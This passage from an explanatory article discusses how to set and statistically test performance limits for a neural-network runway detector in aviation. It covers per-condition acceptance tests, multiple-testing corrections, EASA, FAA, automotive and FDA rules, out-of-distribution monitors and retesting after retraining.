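$$n\ge\frac{1}{2\epsilon^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}$$

With a tolerance $\epsilon$ of 1.2 percentage points (half the gap between 10 and 12.4 percent) and a permitted error probability $\delta$ of 0.1 percent, the calculation gives a sample size of 26,393 independent pictures. Pai notes that less general methods could need fewer. The normal approximation gives about 6,800 for a network that misses 10 percent.

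Giving a neural network a failure probability departs from aviation practice. Engineers have long used such probabilities for hardware, which wears out at random, but not for software, which always gives the same output for the same input. For software, they prescribe how carefully a company must develop it, using levels from A, where failure could be catastrophic, down to E. A trained network is just as deterministic, but Pai argues that its inputs vary, so its failure probability is the combined frequency of all the inputs it gets wrong. The probability can therefore change when the same network is used at another airport.

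### An average, a minimum or a weighted risk

The runway company still has to decide whether its limit applies to the average over the ODD, to every cell or to the total risk. If condition $i$ makes up a share $w_i$ of approaches and the detector succeeds in it with probability $p_i$, the possible rules are

$$\sum_i w_ip_i\ge h,\qquad \min_i p_i\ge h,\qquad \sum_i w_i(1-p_i)s_i\le R_{\max}$$

where $s_i$ is the severity of a failure in that condition. For the runway detector, the natural severity is the chance that the navigation is wrong and the pilot fails to notice. The table uses the success rates from the factorial test of haze and sun, with an invented pilot who misses 20 percent of navigation errors overall:

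| Condition | Share of approaches | Detector fails | Pilot fails to notice | Dangerous approaches per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, sun high or behind | 70% | 1% | 10% | 0.07 |
| Clear, low sun ahead | 18% | 2% | 30% | 0.11 |
| Haze, sun high or behind | 10% | 3% | 60% | 0.18 |
| Haze, low sun ahead | 2% | 40% | 80% | 0.64 |

The detector's average success rate is 97.8 percent, well above 95 percent. It would fail a requirement that every cell reach 95 percent, because its success rate is only 60 percent in haze with a low sun ahead. The total risk is 1.00 per million, just within the limit, and almost two-thirds of it comes from 2 percent of the approaches.

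Multiplying the averages would have given 0.43 per million. The true risk is more than twice as high because the detector and the pilot tend to fail in the same weather.

Both the average and the total risk depend on the mix of conditions. If haze with a low sun ahead rose from 2 to 4 percent of approaches, and the share of the easiest condition fell by the same amount, the average would still be 97.1 percent, but the risk would rise to 1.64 per million. A minimum in every cell doesn't depend on the mix, but a flat 95 percent is stricter than necessary where the pilot sees well and too lenient in haze.

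The company can avoid both problems by deriving a separate limit for each cell from the pilot's performance there. The detector could then fail in up to 10 percent of the easiest approaches, which are clear with the sun elsewhere, 3.3 percent of clear ones with a low sun ahead, 1.7 percent of hazy ones with the sun elsewhere, and 1.25 percent of hazy ones with a low sun ahead. If every cell meets its limit, the total risk stays within one per million for any mix of these conditions. The detector meets the limits in clear air but exceeds them in both hazy cells, even though it succeeds 97 percent of the time in one of them.

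In *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems*, Gariel, Shimanuki and colleagues (2023) propose a similar combination for a network that spots other aircraft. They would set maximum rates of missed and false detections, both overall and in specific situations, and allow worse performance in rare, less dangerous situations. As a demonstration, they divided 379 test images into four ranges of distance, up to 1,500 metres, and found that precision fell with distance. Each range had fewer than 100 images on average, which is too few to check strict limits. Distance is also not a simple guide to danger, because a nearby aircraft is the more urgent threat but spotting a distant one gives the pilot time to turn.

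### Accepting a bad cell, rejecting a good one

Testers see only a sample from each cell, so they need a rule such as "accept the cell if at most $c$ of $n$ trials fail". The rule can go wrong in two ways. If $h$ is the required success rate and $p_1$ a rate that everyone would call good, the probabilities of accepting a cell that falls just short and of rejecting a good one are

$$\alpha=\sum_{k=0}^{c}\binom nk(1-h)^kh^{n-k},\qquad \beta=1-\sum_{k=0}^{c}\binom nk(1-p_1)^kp_1^{\,n-k}$$

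With no failures allowed, $\alpha$ is $h^n$. For a 95 percent requirement, $\alpha$ first falls below 5 percent at 59 trials, where $0.95^{59}$ is 4.8 percent.

Such a short test is hard on good cells. All the plans below keep $\alpha$ under 5 percent:

| Failures allowed | Trials | Chance of rejecting a cell with 99% success |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 45% |
| 1 | 93 | 24% |
| 2 | 124 | 13% |
| 3 | 153 | 7% |

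Because a bad cell that passes puts passengers at risk and a good cell that fails costs the company money, it is reasonable for the authority to fix $\alpha$ and let the company pay for more trials if it wants a lower $\beta$. They have to agree on the plan before testing. Otherwise, a tester who sees one failure in 59 trials could switch to the 93-trial plan and get a second chance to pass.

### A thousand cells

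Testing the runway company's 45 cells at 59 trials each takes 2,655 trials, and testing an ODD with 1,000 cells takes 59,000. Even then, the 95 percent confidence applies to each cell separately, not to the whole region.

Suppose the detector succeeds 99 percent of the time in 900 cells and 94 percent in the other 100. A cell with 94 percent success passes 59 trials without a failure with probability $0.94^{59}$, or 2.6 percent. On average, the company accepts 497 good cells and between two and three bad ones, and there is a 93 percent chance that it accepts at least one bad cell. The bad cells it accepts are usually close to the limit, since a cell with 90 percent success passes only once in 500 tests.

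The simplest correction, named after the mathematician Carlo Bonferroni, divides the permitted error among the cells. To keep the chance of accepting any bad cell below 5 percent, each of the 1,000 tests may have an error of only 0.005 percent:

$$n=\frac{\ln(0.05/1000)}{\ln 0.95}\approx193.1$$

That means 194 trials per cell without a failure, or 194,000 in total. A cell with a 99 percent success rate would pass only 14 percent of the time. Allowing up to seven failures in 471 trials per cell raises that chance to about 90 percent, but takes 471,000 trials.

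Benjamini and Hochberg published a less demanding correction in 1995. It limits the expected share of bad cells among the accepted ones, here to 5 percent. For each cell, testers calculate a p-value, the probability that a cell with exactly 95 percent success would do at least as well in the test. They rank the p-values from smallest to largest, find the largest rank $k$ for which

$$p_{(k)}\le\frac{k}{1000}\times0.05$$

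and accept the first $k$ cells. With 150 trials per cell in the same example, this typically accepts every cell with at most two failures. About 728 of the 900 good cells pass, and on average half a bad one.

Bonferroni's correction suits a safety case in which one bad cell could cause a crash. The Benjamini-Hochberg method is better for mapping where a network works before a company decides what to test further. A Gaussian process can reduce the number of trials by sharing results between neighbouring cells, but accepting a cell then relies on the assumption that performance changes smoothly from one cell to the next.

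### Aviation rules in late 2026

No aviation authority has published a success rate that every network must reach. EASA (2026) asks for evidence that a system works safely and reliably within its declared operational domain, and expects applicants to link that evidence to their safety assessment.

EASA's binding rules are still proposals. In November 2025 it published the first set, NPA 2025-07, which contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the European Union's AI Act. According to Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, comments closed in March, and in September the proposal was still awaiting EASA's responses. A second proposal is meant to adapt the general requirements to individual areas of aviation. EASA released proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper on 3 June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. Issue 2, from March 2024, is therefore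 still the latest finished guidance.

Issue 2 describes a derivation much like Pai's. The applicant lists the ways the network can fail, chooses performance measures and translates them into failure probabilities. They then add a margin for the difference between performance on known and new data, and work out how later processing, such as the 6-of-12 rule, changes the result. EASA warns that these errors are averages. It also suggests identifying parts of the ODD with unusually high errors and limiting the system's use there, which comes close to defining an acceptable operating region.

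For now, EASA won't accept networks in items at levels A or B, the two most critical. SAE International, an engineering association, and EUROCAE, a European aviation standards body, are writing an industry standard that excludes the same levels. In *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), they limit the first issue to networks that learn from labeled examples and stop learning before they enter service. They describe safety in machine learning as "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". They planned to publish the standard in June 2026, after a first ballot drew about 1,800 comments, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists it as a draft, with a new target of 31 December 2026.

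The FAA works from individual applications instead. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) describes a small network from Collins Aerospace that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. The company chose it partly because it is low-risk, at level D. The FAA has approved a method for showing that the network complies with existing rules, using evidence about its ODD, training data and test results. This experience is useful, but a missed runway is a much harder case than a bad altitude recommendation, which a pilot can ignore.

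### Cars, weapons and medical devices

Carmakers use ISO 21448, a 2022 standard for hazards that arise although nothing in the vehicle has broken, such as a camera that mistakes a white lorry for the sky. It sorts scenarios by whether engineers know about them and whether they are hazardous:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Evidence supports safe operation | Engineers must redesign or restrict the system |
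| Unknown | Nobody has examined the scenario | Engineers must search for the scenario |

ISO 21448, a safety standard for road vehicles, classifies driving scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. An acceptable operating region should contain only scenarios that are known and not hazardous. Testing makes unknown scenarios known, and redesign makes hazardous scenarios non-hazardous. Under the standard, companies choose their own acceptance criterion, such as a crash rate no worse than that of human drivers, and then a validation target, such as a distance to drive without a certain kind of event. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adds guidance for AI in road vehicles, including how to derive requirements for a network and its data. It is a "publicly available specification", a provisional document that ISO must later renew, turn into a full standard or withdraw.

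US defence programmes traditionally give each important requirement two values. The threshold is the lowest acceptable performance, and the objective is what the users would like. A runway detector with a threshold of 95 percent and an objective of 99 percent passes at 97 percent. The Pentagon's joint requirements process used this format for many years, until the Secretary of Defense ordered an end to it in August 2025. The test plan also has to name the conditions, because the two values don't specify whether 95 percent is an average or a minimum.

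For medical devices, the important cells are often groups of patients. In draft guidance from January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks makers of AI-enabled devices to report performance by subgroups such as sex, age, race and clinical site, but it sets no common pass mark. Results for small subgroups are again imprecise. If a device detects a disease in 19 of the 20 patients who have it in one group, the 95 percent confidence interval for its true detection rate runs from about 75 to almost 100 percent.

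### Monitors and fallback

A visibility limit protects people only if the detector stops operating in thicker haze. EASA expects designers to detect inputs outside the ODD and to provide a safe response. This is easy for a few measured variables. The runway company could switch the detector off when a weather sensor measures visibility below 5 km and back on only when it rises above 6 km, so that the detector doesn't repeatedly switch on and off near the limit.

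Images are harder to check. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) distinguishes the operational design domain (ODD) from the part of it that a network has learned. An image of a runway in haze with the sun ahead can fall within every stated range and still be unfamiliar to the network, because the training data lacked such images or the network learned the wrong thing from them. A monitor of visibility and sun angle will not raise an alarm, so designers add a second monitor that judges whether the image itself is unfamiliar.

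Such monitors miss many unfamiliar inputs. *ReAct* (Sun, Guo and Li, 2021) tested several on an ImageNet network, using pictures of things outside its classes, with each monitor set to accept 95 percent of familiar pictures. A monitor that used only the network's confidence let through an average of 67 percent of the unfamiliar ones. The paper's own method, which first caps unusually high activity inside the network, let through an average of 31 percent, ranging from 20 percent for plants to 47 percent for textures. Later methods have reduced these rates further. These tests used new kinds of objects rather than a familiar runway in unfamiliar weather, so the runway company has to measure its own monitor's miss rate.

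Suppose its monitor also misses 31 percent and raises a false alarm in 5 percent of ordinary approaches, and that 1,000 out of 100,000 approaches unexpectedly have snow on the runway. The monitor catches 690 of these and raises 4,950 false alarms, so 88 percent of its alarms are false. Pilots may soon ignore the monitor. If the 5 percent applied to each picture rather than each approach, and the errors were independent, 92 percent of approaches with 50 pictures would have at least one false alarm. Requiring several alarms in a row would help, for the same reason that the no-entry system uses 12 pictures.

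The monitor's misses matter most when they coincide with the detector's failures. If the detector fails on 40 percent of snowy approaches and the monitor misses 31 percent of the same approaches at random, the detector fails without an alarm on about 12 percent of them. If the monitor's misses all occur where the detector fails, the figure could be as high as 31 percent.

Other monitors check the network's output. Gariel and colleagues suggest checking whether a detected aircraft appears and disappears between frames, and limiting how far a network can influence the controls. In each case, the fallback has to be safe at the moment of the alarm. At 40 metres per second, an alarm 5 km from the runway leaves the pilot about two minutes to check the instruments or abandon the approach, while an alarm at 500 metres leaves 12 seconds.

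EASA also wants companies to set targets, thresholds and evaluation periods for performance in service, and to record enough data to check their original assumptions. The runway company should set one threshold for the share of approaches flown in haze with a low sun ahead. The risk was already at its limit when that share was 2 percent, so even a small rise should trigger a review.

### Retesting after retraining

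Retraining can change a network's answer to any picture, including in cells that the developers did not mean to change. A retrained detector might correct its answers on 30 test pictures in haze but get 20 wrong in clear air that the old version got right. Its overall score would rise even though it had become worse in the most common conditions. Running both versions on the same pictures is an easy way to find these gains and losses.

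Strictly, an acceptable operating region applies only to one version of one network. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that under EASA's guidance, approval doesn't carry over automatically even when only the computer that runs the network changes. The company has to analyse the effect of the change and decide which parts of the assessment to repeat. The FAA will start with networks that stay fixed once they are in use.

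Retesting also gives a weak cell more chances to pass. If each new version succeeds only 95 percent of the time in some cell and the company runs a fresh 59-trial test after each of five rounds of retraining, the chance that at least one version passes is 22 percent. The company can divide the permitted 5 percent chance of a false pass among the planned rounds, as Bonferroni's correction does among cells. If each round gets 1 percent, a cell needs 90 trials without a failure to pass.

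The FDA's final guidance from December 2024 lets a manufacturer submit the changes it plans to make through retraining, along with the method for testing them and an assessment of their effects. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application each time. This keeps a company from choosing its acceptance test after seeing the new results, although the plan's value still depends on the quality of its tests.

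### A fixed region in an open world

Conditions can change after testers have defined the acceptable region. An airport may install brighter lights, paint new markings or build a solar farm beside the runway. The company's table has no cell for solar farms, so it would still show the region as acceptable even if the detector had started to mistake the panels for tarmac.

Pai treats most failures on unusual inputs as a sign that engineers described the ODD badly, just as conventional software engineers treat a crash on an odd input as a missing requirement. That is the right response once somebody knows about the solar farm, but it doesn't protect the first aircraft to encounter one, and the monitors may well miss it too.

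Surprises do, however, leave a statistical trace. Suppose the company logs 10,000 approaches and notes every condition that its list left out. If 12 of these surprises occurred exactly once, a formula by Alan Turing and I. J. Good estimates the chance that the next approach will bring an entirely new one:

$$P(\text{new})\approx\frac{N_1}{n}=\frac{12}{10{,}000}=0.12\%$$

where $N_1$ is the number of surprises seen once and $n$ the number of approaches. The estimate assumes that the world keeps producing surprises at the same rate and that somebody notices them. But it gives a size to a problem that people often describe as unknowable.

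Whether 0.12 percent is tolerable depends on the other safeguards. If the detector failed at every new surprise, those failures would use up only a small part of a 5 percent limit, provided the pilot could still see the runway. For a system that may fail only once in a million approaches, the same failures would amount to 1,200 times the limit, even if the detector worked perfectly in every cell the company tested.
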